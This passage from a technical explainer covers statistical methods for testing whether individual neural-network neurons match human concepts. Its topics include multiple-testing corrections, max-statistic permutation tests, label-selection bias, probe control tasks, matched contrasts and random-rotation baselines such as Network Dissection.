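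For 55,296 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0000009. Holm barely improves on it in a search this large, since even after 100 rejections its threshold is only 0.2% higher. Benjamini–Hochberg helps much more if many pairs are associated. With 500 rejections, its threshold is 0.00045, 500 times the Bonferroni threshold. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides this by 11.5, giving 0.00004.

*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to a search for connections between 80 nerve cells. With 6,320 possible directed connections, about 316 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level by chance. The study accepts a false discovery rate of 10% because it aims to generate hypotheses, which it then compares with independent maps of the wiring.

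A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the whole list. It does not mean that each pair on the list has a 5% chance of being false, and a pair near the cutoff is more likely to be false than one at the top.

A permutation test needs at least 1.1 million shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000009. It would need about 2,200 to reach the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold with 500 rejections.

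### The maximum-statistic test

Brain-imaging researchers test thousands or even millions of locations at once, and many use a permutation test that needs far fewer shuffles. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, describe the method. For neurons and concepts, it works as follows:

1. The analyst computes the association matrix for the real data.
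2. The analyst shuffles the label rows among the inputs. Each row stays whole, so all 24 labels of a visit move together, and the activations stay in place.
3. The analyst recomputes all 55,296 scores and records only the highest.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. For each real pair, the analyst counts how many of the recorded maxima are at least as high as its score, adds 1 and divides by 1,000. The result is the corrected p-value.

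If three of the 999 maxima reach a pair's score, the pair's corrected p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004. The analyst can also compute a single cutoff for the whole matrix. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* sets this cutoff at the 51st highest of the 1,000 maxima, including the one from the real data. Every pair that scores above it is significant at the 0.05 level.

The test controls the family-wise error rate because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes, a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its highest score passes the cutoff. Under the global null, the real maximum is drawn from the same distribution as the shuffled maxima, so it passes the cutoff at most 5% of the time.

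Correlations among neurons or among diagnoses need no separate correction, because the shuffle breaks only the link between activations and labels. It leaves the table of activations unchanged, so two neurons that duplicate each other in the real data still do so in every shuffled dataset. It also moves each row of labels as a unit, which preserves the correlations between diagnoses.

The benefit can be large. Suppose the 2,304 neurons consist of 48 copies each of 48 different neurons, and the different neurons and the concepts are independent. A Bonferroni correction still counts 55,296 tests and requires a score about 4.8 standard errors above the null value. The maximum-statistic test requires about 3.9 standard errors, because each shuffled matrix contains only 1,152 different scores.

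999 shuffles are enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.001, however many pairs are tested. If the true corrected p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 999 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.007, so more shuffles are useful for making borderline results more precise.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer et al.) uses this correction. Its 4,608 neurons and 660 diagnosis codes from all three levels form about 3 million pairs. With a Bonferroni correction over all of them, a permutation test would need about 61 million shuffles for any pair to reach significance.

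#### Scores have to be comparable

The maximum score is informative only if all the scores vary by about the same amount under the null. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend statistics whose null distribution does not depend on unknown features of the data. AUC is not such a statistic, because it varies more by chance for rare labels. In a search over 2,304 independent neurons and 50,000 photographs, a single concept with 50 examples would push the cutoff to about 0.67. For a concept with 10,000 examples, that cutoff is 52 standard errors above 0.5. The test would still control false positives, but it would miss almost every association with a common concept. Dividing each score's distance from 0.5 by its standard error solves this.

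Selectivity has a similar problem. In *ConceptTracer*, a neuron's share averages 1/24 over the high-level diagnosis codes and 1/354 over the low-level ones, so a maximum over both levels would nearly always come from a high-level code.

Converting every score to a p-value and recording the smallest also makes the scores comparable, but Winkler and colleagues warn that it can reduce power considerably. With 1,000 arrangements of the data, each pair has its highest score in one arrangement, where its p-value is 0.001. The 55,296 pairs therefore produce an average of about 55 such p-values per arrangement. Unless the pairs are very strongly correlated, the smallest p-value is 0.001 in almost every arrangement, so no pair can stand out in the real data.

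#### Naming the pairs that pass

The shuffles remove every association, so they simulate the global null, but the analyst can still use the cutoff to identify individual associated pairs. If some pairs are really associated, the unassociated ones are only part of the matrix, so their highest score tends to be lower than the highest score in a fully shuffled matrix. The cutoff is therefore strict enough for them. This assumes that the scores of unassociated pairs vary together in the same way whether or not other pairs are associated, which may be only approximately true.

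### Choosing a label and testing it on the same images

Searching for one neuron's best label creates the same problem on a smaller scale. INVERT chooses among 1,473 ImageNet labels and tests the chosen label on the same photographs it used to choose it. For a neuron with no relation to any label, about 74 of the 1,473 would have a p-value below 0.05.

The standard error gives an estimate of the best AUC such a neuron would reach. Each of the 1,000 single classes has 50 photographs, so the standard error is 0.041. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best AUC is about 0.63, and it exceeds 0.66 for one neuron in 20. The 473 broader categories seldom have the highest AUC by chance because their AUCs vary less. Across 500 such neurons, the best AUC would be about 0.69.

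Searching for combinations of labels makes chance results look even more significant. Bykov and colleagues tried minimum label sizes of 0.2% and 0.5% of the photographs, or 100 and 250 images. A search can meet these minimums by joining the classes that happened to score highest:

| Classes joined by "or" | Photographs | Typical AUC by chance | Uncorrected two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
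| 2 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.62 | 0.0000000002 |

The AUC barely changes, but the p-value falls sharply because the test treats the larger group as chosen in advance. A p-value below 0.005, which Bykov and colleagues report for the labels of one neuron, is therefore weak evidence by itself. The AUCs are often much more convincing. For neuron 88 of ResNet18, the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" reached 0.96, far higher than a search among unrelated labels would produce. The selection problem matters most for labels with AUCs between about 0.6 and 0.7.

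One remedy is to choose the label using half of the photographs and test it on the other half, much as the Kansas State group does with separate test images. With 25 photographs per class in each half, a neuron unrelated to any label would typically have a best AUC of 0.69 in the first half, but an expected AUC of 0.5 for the same label in the second. The second half also gives a fair estimate of the label's AUC, which is useful even when the association is real, because estimates of selected effects tend to be too large, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* warns. The analyst still has to correct for the number of neurons, but not for the 1,473 labels.

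The other remedy is to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. The analyst shuffles the label rows, runs INVERT again with the same settings, and records the best AUC it finds. Shuffling whole rows keeps the categories consistent, so every photograph labelled "dog" is still labelled "mammal". The best AUC with the real labels has to beat these recorded values. If the search allows combinations, the shuffled searches also find combinations that score well by chance, so the analyst does not have to count how many the program considered. To test many neurons, the analyst records the best AUC over all of them in each shuffle.

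For a single neuron and single-class labels, the shuffled search requires an AUC of about 0.66 on all 50 photographs. A one-sided held-out test requires about 0.60, but it has only 25 photographs for choosing the label and 25 for testing it. The shuffled search takes 999 extra searches and corrects the p-value but not the reported AUC, which is still the highest of many and probably too high.

### Guarantees for a chosen label

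A label can be statistically significant without being the best one. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng study how close a chosen label's measured score is to its true score, and how often a different sample of images would change the label.

Their guarantee for the score assumes a finite list of labels and images drawn independently from the same distribution. For AUC, with C candidate labels and M images, the margin of error for a label that applies to a share ρ of the images is

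√[ ln(2C/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)M) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every label's measured AUC is within that label's margin of its true AUC. This guarantee holds for all labels at once, so it also holds for whichever one the search picks. The proof splits the permitted error probability δ equally among the labels, as a Bonferroni correction does.

For INVERT's 1,473 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin for a class with 50 photographs is 0.33, so a measured AUC of 0.95 guarantees only a true AUC of at least 0.62. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,200 photographs per class, and a class with 10,000 has a margin of 0.03. The chosen label's true score can also fall short of the best label's by up to twice the margin, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a choice between two classes with 50 photographs each.

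The margin is wide partly because it has to hold for every possible neuron. Yan and colleagues measured a much lower error for AUC on the output neurons of ResNet-50 on ImageNet than in their simulations, probably because these neurons separate their classes well.

They also suggest switching to a measure that converges faster when labels are rare, but fast convergence does not make a measure informative. Accuracy converged fastest in their simulation of a label that applies to 0.1% of inputs. The simulated neuron was active on 90% of the inputs with the concept and had an accuracy of 95%, while a neuron that is never active would have had an accuracy of 99.9%.

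#### Sets of labels

Yan and colleagues measure stability by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the images and running the labelling method on each. They then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and give the neuron this set instead of a single label.

They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with words:

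| Network | Network Dissection: runs won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

A published Network Dissection label for ConvNeXt-Base is thus often one of several the method could have produced from similar images. The check adds little computation because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

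Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is on the candidate list and that its true score exceeds every other label's by some minimum gap. If the set covers 95 of the 100 runs and leaves out the right label, that label can have won at most five, which is very unlikely if each run has a good chance of finding it. The formula for the bound differs between the theorem and its proof. More fundamentally, they treat the runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same images. If those images favour a wrong label, that label will win most of the runs.

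A label set shows which labels might win on similar data, while a p-value shows how likely unrelated labels are to score as high. Even a neuron unrelated to any concept gets a label set. With only two candidate labels, about one such neuron in 20 would keep the same label in at least 97% of the runs because the original images happened to favour it. Conversely, the label of a neuron that does respond to dogs can look unstable. If the list contains both "dog" and "canine", each may win about half the runs, even though both associations have tiny p-values.

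## Comparing the concept with arbitrary and related concepts

A label can describe a neuron badly even when their association remains significant after every correction for multiple testing. Most of the tests so far compare a real concept with labels assigned to inputs at random, but real concepts have structure. For example, occurrences of the same word tend to have the same part of speech, and photographs of dogs look alike. Under the arbitrary-concept null, the neuron is associated with the concept no more strongly than with arbitrary labels of the same size and structure.

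To test this null, the analyst chooses a procedure for generating such labels, draws K sets of them and scores the neuron on each set. If b of the K arbitrary concepts score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / (K + 1), as with random shuffles. But this test rests on a different assumption, that the real concept's score is exchangeable with the arbitrary concepts' scores if the null is true.

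### Keeping the structure of the concept

In a hypothetical text of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 are nouns. One neuron is active only on the 200 occurrences of the word "time", so all of its active tokens are nouns. If the analyst shuffles the noun labels among the tokens, the chance that all 200 active tokens receive one is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. If the analyst instead gives each distinct word the noun label with a probability of 20%, all 200 occurrences of "time" receive the label together or not at all, so the p-value is 0.2. The p-value under shuffling is so small because the neuron's active tokens are all repetitions of one word.

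Visual similarity among photographs has a comparable effect. The AUC for n labelled photographs in a large collection is close to an average of n rescaled ranks. If the photographs are similar and their ranks have a pairwise correlation of r, the variance of that average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as for unrelated photographs. With 50 photographs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, which raises the standard error from 0.041 to 0.134. An AUC of 0.70 is then 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, instead of 4.9.

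If the analyst chose a class in advance, they can compare its AUC with those of the other 999 ImageNet classes, which are also visually coherent groups. But if they chose the class because it had the highest AUC, it always ranks first, and the p-value is 0.001 for any neuron. New photographs solve the selection problem under the pair-independence null, but they don't solve it here, because a neuron that happens to respond to the typical lighting of one class will respond to it in new photographs too. The analyst would have to compare the best real class with the best of 1,000 arbitrary but coherent groups, such as clusters of photographs with similar colours and textures.

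### Control tasks

The best-known arbitrary concepts come from research on probes that use a whole layer's activations instead of a single neuron's. A probe with many parameters can simply learn which tag goes with which word, so its accuracy does not show that the layer represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For each distinct word they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave it to every occurrence of the word regardless of context. They then trained the same kinds of probe on the real tags and on the random ones:

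| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity score in the TabPFN study. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest one does nearly as well on tags that it can only have memorised. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

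The control can also change which layer ranks higher. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger difference between real and control accuracy (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself.

A difference between two accuracies is not by itself a significance test. To get a p-value, the analyst would have to draw many random assignments, for example 99, and train a probe on each. Testing a single neuron by AUC takes less compute and avoids the problem of memorisation, because there is no probe to train. The dependence of labels on words still matters, as the example of the "time" neuron shows.

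*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the random tags used in control tasks are unlike natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for a control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. Random tags keep the link between word and label but ignore context, so doing better on real tags than on random ones may only show that context matters.

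*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment had indicated the opposite. The study therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. If a layer encodes which word it is processing, a probe can use that information to look up any label that depends on the word, even a random one. A small difference between accuracy on real and random tags can therefore reflect how clearly the layer represents words as well as how much the probe can memorise.

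Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random tag to each unique word, as in the original method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) includes control tasks in a study of whether a linear probe can identify the internal states that lead a language model to a correct answer. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. Taken literally, that is a label shuffle, which would make the "time" neuron look like a noun neuron.

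### Random image sets in TCAV

In 2018 Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV, a method that tests whether an image classifier uses a concept such as "striped" when it recognises a class such as "zebra". TCAV represents the concept as a direction that combines many neurons. The analyst finds this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images from those for random images. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The analyst then compares the TCAV score with scores for directions learned from random sets of images, to judge whether it is more than chance.

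A random set can contain as many images as the striped set, but its images have less in common visually. A direction learned from photographs of grassland might also pass the test, because zebras often stand on grass. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the striped direction affects the prediction more consistently than directions learned from mixed images, but not that stripes are the reason. Comparing the striped set with sets of spotted, checked or grassy images would be a stricter test.

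Separately, the direction may not represent the concept at all. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise TCAV for not evaluating the quality of the directions it learns. A direction could affect the prediction of "zebra" and still be a poor detector of stripes.

### Matched contrasts

A matched contrast compares inputs that differ in the tested concept but agree on a related one. In a made-up example with 10,000 photographs, a neuron responds to snow, but the analyst tests the label "mountain". A photograph with snow has a 95% chance of activating the neuron more than one without snow, and mountains make no difference.

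| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 300 | 100 |
| No mountain | 300 | 9,300 |

Three-quarters of the mountains have snow, compared with about 3% of the other photographs. The AUC for "mountain" is therefore 0.82, which is 22 standard errors above 0.5. If none of 999 arbitrary groups of 400 similar photographs reaches 0.82, the analyst also rejects the arbitrary-concept null, with a p-value of 0.001. Yet the label is wrong, as the matched contrasts show:

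| Photographs compared | What differs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All mountains against everything else | mountains and snow | 0.82 |
| Mountains without snow against photographs with neither | mountains | 0.50 |
| Snowy mountains against other snowy scenes | mountains | 0.50 |
| Snowy scenes without mountains against photographs with neither | snow | 0.95 |

The null for such a comparison is conditional independence. If A is the activation, M the label "mountain" and S the label "snow", then for every a and for both values of s,

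P(A ≤ a | M = 1, S = s) = P(A ≤ a | M = 0, S = s).

The analyst can test whether the neuron's activation is associated with mountains after accounting for snow by shuffling the "mountain" labels separately among photographs with snow and those without. Each shuffled dataset then has as many snowy photographs labeled "mountain" as the real one. These restricted shuffles form a group, so the permutation test is valid if photographs are exchangeable within each set.

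The second comparison has only 100 mountains without snow, so its standard error is 0.029 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56. This rules out a strong preference for mountains but not a slight one. If every mountain in the collection had snow, the analyst could not make this comparison without finding more photographs.

A matched contrast also rules out only the explanation the analyst thought of. The neuron in the example might respond to large white areas instead of snow, and testing that would require photographs of white sand or bedsheets. For the six "snowy mountain" neurons that Sen Sarma and colleagues found, photographs of snowy streets and bare mountains would separate a response to snow from a response to mountains.

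### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Related concepts can also contain one another, as "animal" contains "dog". A neuron that responds to all dogs will have some association with "dalmatian" and some with "animal", and a good score should be lower for both than for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues developed two checks for this in 2025. Both start from the best or known label for a neuron and alter it at random:

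- In the Missing Labels test, each input with the concept loses its label with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the Extra Labels test, randomly chosen inputs without the concept gain the label until there are about twice as many labelled inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad.

The result of each test is the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

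They use "recall" for the share of the neuron's active inputs that have the concept, and "precision" for the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Many other studies swap the two names. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. These are the average results for real neurons across eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Measure | Missing Labels test | Extra Labels test |
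|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| AUC (activation predicts label) | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| Reversed AUC (label predicts whether the neuron is active) | 94.96% | 59.18% |

Recall fails the Extra Labels test because adding labels cannot reduce the share of active inputs that are labelled. Precision fails the Missing Labels test because removing labels at random does not change, on average, the share of labelled inputs that activate the neuron. F1 and IoU pass both tests because they penalise both extra and missing labels.

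#### What the AUC percentages count

In one setting, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the reversed version of AUC, which they call AUC, on about 1,330 output neurons of the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Removing half the labels (the Missing Labels test) lowered the score by more than 0.001 for 95.86% of the neurons, or about 1,275, while doubling the labels (the Extra Labels test) did so for only 29.25%, or about 389.

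The ordinary AUC, which INVERT and the Mann–Whitney test use, fails in the opposite way. In the same setting, it scored 21.43% on the Missing Labels test and 99.92% on the Extra Labels test. The Missing Labels score depends heavily on how far the AUC must fall for the fall to count. It is 78.35% with a cutoff of 0.0001 and 3.68% with a cutoff of 0.01.

An original calculation shows why. Imagine a neuron that ranks the 50 photographs of one ImageNet class above the other 49,950, and count it as active on its top 50:

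| Label | Labelled photographs | AUC | Standard errors above 0.5 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 1.00 | 12.2 | 1.00 |
| Half the labels missing | 25 | 0.9998 | 8.7 | 0.50 |
| As many random labels added | 100 | 0.75 | 8.7 | 0.50 |

When half the labels are missing, 25 photographs that strongly activate the neuron count as negatives, too few among 49,975 to affect the AUC noticeably. If a share γ of the inputs has the concept, the AUC of a perfect neuron falls by γ / (2(2 − γ)), which is 0.00025 for an ImageNet class and 0.17 for a concept present in half the inputs. The problem therefore affects only rare concepts. On a set of bird photographs where every concept applied to at least 5% of the images, the ordinary AUC scored 100% on both tests.

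For all three labels in the table, the test strongly rejects independence and the AUC exceeds a minimum of 0.7. A significant AUC therefore shows that a neuron ranks the labelled inputs highly, but for a rare concept it is weak evidence that the label covers everything the neuron responds to. An analyst who wants to claim that the label fits should also report F1 or IoU. Another option is the harmonic mean of the two AUCs, which passes both tests on simulated neurons. On real neurons, it passed for ViT-B-16 but narrowly missed the 90% mark on the Missing Labels test for a hidden layer of ResNet-50.

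Real categories are not random subsets, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ViT-B-16 with actual subclasses and broader classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true for IoU, which still passed with 91.58% and 99.79%. But the reversed AUC rose from 17.47% to 52.11% on the Extra Labels test, so for some measures a real broader class is easier to detect than a random one.

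### Why a list of concepts cannot show that there is only one

Even a neuron that passes every matched contrast on a list may respond to something that is not on the list. Neuroscientists face the same problem with "concept cells", nerve cells that seem to respond to just one person or object. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, analysed recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region of the brain involved in memory. Patients had looked at an average of 97 images of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In the hippocampus, 1,019 of the 1,194 recorded units did not respond to any image, 113 responded to exactly one, and 62 responded to more than one. (A unit is a recorded signal that may combine several cells.)

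A response to only one of 97 images does not show that each of the 113 units represents a single concept. A unit that responds to 3.1% of all concepts has a 5% chance of not responding to any of 96 others chosen at random, so one response in 97 images is compatible with a response rate of up to about 3%. A person can recognise an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 objects, which Magyar and Collins consider too low an estimate for the number of concepts in a brain. Even so, 3% of that range is 300 to 900 objects. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 other concepts without a response.

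Magyar and Collins got around this by pooling the units. A model in which every unit responds to the same share of images fitted very badly, with a chi-squared value of about 510 where about 4 would be normal. A model with two groups fitted the hippocampus well, with about 6% of the units responding to 2.6% of the images and the rest to about 0.1%. The same model fitted the parahippocampal cortex poorly, so it does not hold across the wider region. Allowing for units that combine two cells lowered the 0.1% estimate to about 0.06% per cell.

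They then related this response rate to the number of concepts per cell:

response rate = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts.

If a brain stores a million concepts, a rate of 0.06% means that the number of concepts each cell helps represent, multiplied by the number of concepts active at a time, is 600. A cell would help represent 600 concepts if only one were active at a time, or 60 if ten were. The million is an assumption, but even with 10,000 concepts the product would be 6. It would be 1 if each cell represented one concept and one concept were active at a time.

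The same calculation gives the limit for a neuron in an artificial network. If a neuron in TabPFN followed one of 24 diagnosis codes and none of the other 23, it could still follow up to 12% of all diagnoses, assuming the 24 are a random sample. (The selectivity score also depends on the length of the list.) INVERT's 1,473 labels would reduce the limit to about 0.2% if they were independent, but many overlap. The labels also cover only things that people photograph and name, so testing them reveals little about whether a neuron responds to textures or combinations that have no name.

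A longer list can also change which concept a cell appears to represent. One well-known cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and researchers later found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series. Magyar and Collins suggest that such a cell may represent something the picture brings to mind, such as a memory of the show. They also expect response rates to depend on the type of stimulus, so a cell that rarely responds to famous faces might respond often to music.

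### A different dataset, a different concept

The choice of inputs has the same effect as the choice of concepts. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. Some neurons seemed to have a clear meaning when the researchers looked at the inputs from one dataset that activated them most, but a completely different meaning when they used another dataset.

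If a neuron responds to both dates and song titles, its strongest activations might all be on dates in an encyclopedia and on song titles in a collection of music reviews. In the encyclopedia, "date" could score higher than arbitrary labels and every matched contrast simply because there are hardly any song titles to compare it with.

Oikarinen and colleagues see a second cause in the method. Looking only at the inputs with the highest activations measures recall, which cannot detect a label that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to dates of battles, all its top inputs contain dates, so "date" has perfect recall even though most dates leave the neuron inactive. A second dataset might not correct this error, because its top inputs could be battle dates too. The analyst would also need to check dates of other events, including those with low activations.

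## Comparing neurons with random directions

Even if a neuron passes every comparison with other labels, almost any direction in the layer might match the concept just as well. The random-direction null hypothesis is that neurons match concepts no better than randomly rotated axes of the same layer do. To test it, the analyst keeps the inputs and labels but replaces the neurons with these axes, each a weighted sum of all the neurons.

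If x is the list of N activations for one input, a rotation matrix Q turns it into a new list, r = Qx. Robinson (2025) points out that the rotation preserves the distances between activation patterns and all the information a linear classifier could decode. The rest of the network could also recover x by multiplying r by the transpose of Q. If neurons are not special directions, the rotated axes should therefore match as many concepts as the neurons do.

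The analyst chooses a statistic for the layer, such as the number of concepts that at least one axis matches, and recomputes it for many random rotations. The analyst then calculates the p-value with the same formula as for random shuffles. Rotations form a group, so they meet Hemerik and Goeman's condition for a valid test.

### A 45-degree rotation

Suppose that neuron 1 is active on every photograph with a dog and neuron 2 on every photograph with a car. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with axis A, which is (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2, and axis B, which is (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2. The AUCs assume equal numbers of the four kinds of photograph:

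| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Axis A | Axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUC for "dog"** | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| **AUC for "car"** | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Axis A increases for both dogs and cars, while axis B increases for cars and decreases for dogs. The rotation loses no information, since (A − B)/√2 recovers neuron 1. But if a match requires an AUC of at least 0.9, the neurons match two concepts and the rotated axes match none.

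A rotation can also create clean detectors. If the network had learned axes A and B as its neurons, turning them back by 45 degrees would have produced two. A random rotation is very unlikely to do this in a large layer. With 256 neurons, the largest weight that any neuron has on a random axis is typically about 0.19, so the axis doesn't closely resemble any of them.

### Network Dissection

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that single neurons in the higher layers of a network were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis and tested it on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise scenes. They studied the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5. Each unit outputs one number for each location in an image, so the inputs here are locations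 rather than whole images.

The concepts were 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as active on the 0.5% of locations with its highest activations and computed the IoU between those areas and each concept. A unit counted as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04. They scored the layer by the number of distinct concepts with a detector.

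After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and they multiplied the angle of each turn by a fraction α, from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of detectors fell as α increased.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on two other versions of AlexNet and found a drop in both. Ten rotations cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09, so the evidence comes from the size of the drop. To check that the rotated activations remained usable, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers from scratch on either the original or the rotated activations. The accuracy was almost the same (51.9% and 51.7%).

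#### What the cut-off of 0.04 means

The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention and has no error rate attached to it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. For a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels and independent of the concept, the expected IoU is below 0.005, so 0.04 is well above the chance average. How much overlap it requires depends on the size of the concept:

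| Share of pixels with the concept | Share of the unit's active pixels that must show the concept |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 5% | 42% |
| more than 12.5% | impossible, even with perfect overlap |

A detector for a small object may therefore be active mostly on other things. The same cut-off applies to the rotated axes, so comparing them with the neurons is still fair.

The 80% drop is also measured across the whole layer. Some rotated axes still passed the cut-off, and the count does not show which of the original detectors were better than a random axis could be. The count is of distinct concepts, so ten units that detect dogs count only once.

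#### Why top examples can hide the difference

Szegedy and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because they judged directions by the images that activated them most, which can mislead. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the images that most activated the best rotated axis for "head" looked highly consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

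Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The annotators could tell top sentences from random ones, but neurons had no advantage over random directions. Either BERT's axes are unremarkable in the layer tested, or looking at top examples is too lenient a test to show the difference.

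### What makes an axis special

If a rotation loses no information, there is no obvious reason for training to favour the neurons' own axes. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) attribute this preference to the activation function, which many networks apply to each neuron separately. The ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero.

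The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the ReLU, but not one applied before it. Suppose two inputs give the values (−1, 1) and (−3, 1) before the ReLU. Both become (0, 1) after it. If the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example comes first, the values are (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 2.83), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.83). No matrix can turn (0, 1) into both of these results, so later layers cannot compensate for the rotation by adjusting their weights.

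Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes that pass through a ReLU in this way are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Both leave the set of axes unchanged. Without an activation function, every invertible linear change passes through, so the neurons' axes have no special status.

They tested this prediction by repeating the rotation experiment on three classifiers trained on ImageNet:

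| Network | Activation function at the output of the block | Number of concept detectors after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | falls |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it differs from the ordinary one mainly in lacking the ReLU. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer detectors before rotation, so rotation could not reduce the number by as much. This makes the absence of a drop weaker evidence.

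In ConvNeXt, the number of detectors rose after rotation, so the neurons matched fewer concepts than random axes did. Having too few detectors at the start cannot explain this rise. The result also contradicts the random-direction null, but with the neurons doing worse than random axes instead of better. An analyst who counts only rotations that do at least as well as the neurons would get a large p-value and miss this. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise inside the blocks of the ResNets and call it surprising. An activation function can explain why neurons differ from random directions, but it does not guarantee that they match human concepts better.

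Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed at about 50%. They suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether some axes also help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. In every layer tested, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate. This supports the idea that activation functions make some axes more useful than others. However, the measure of matching also responds to similarity between whole layers, so the better accuracy may not come from the axes alone.

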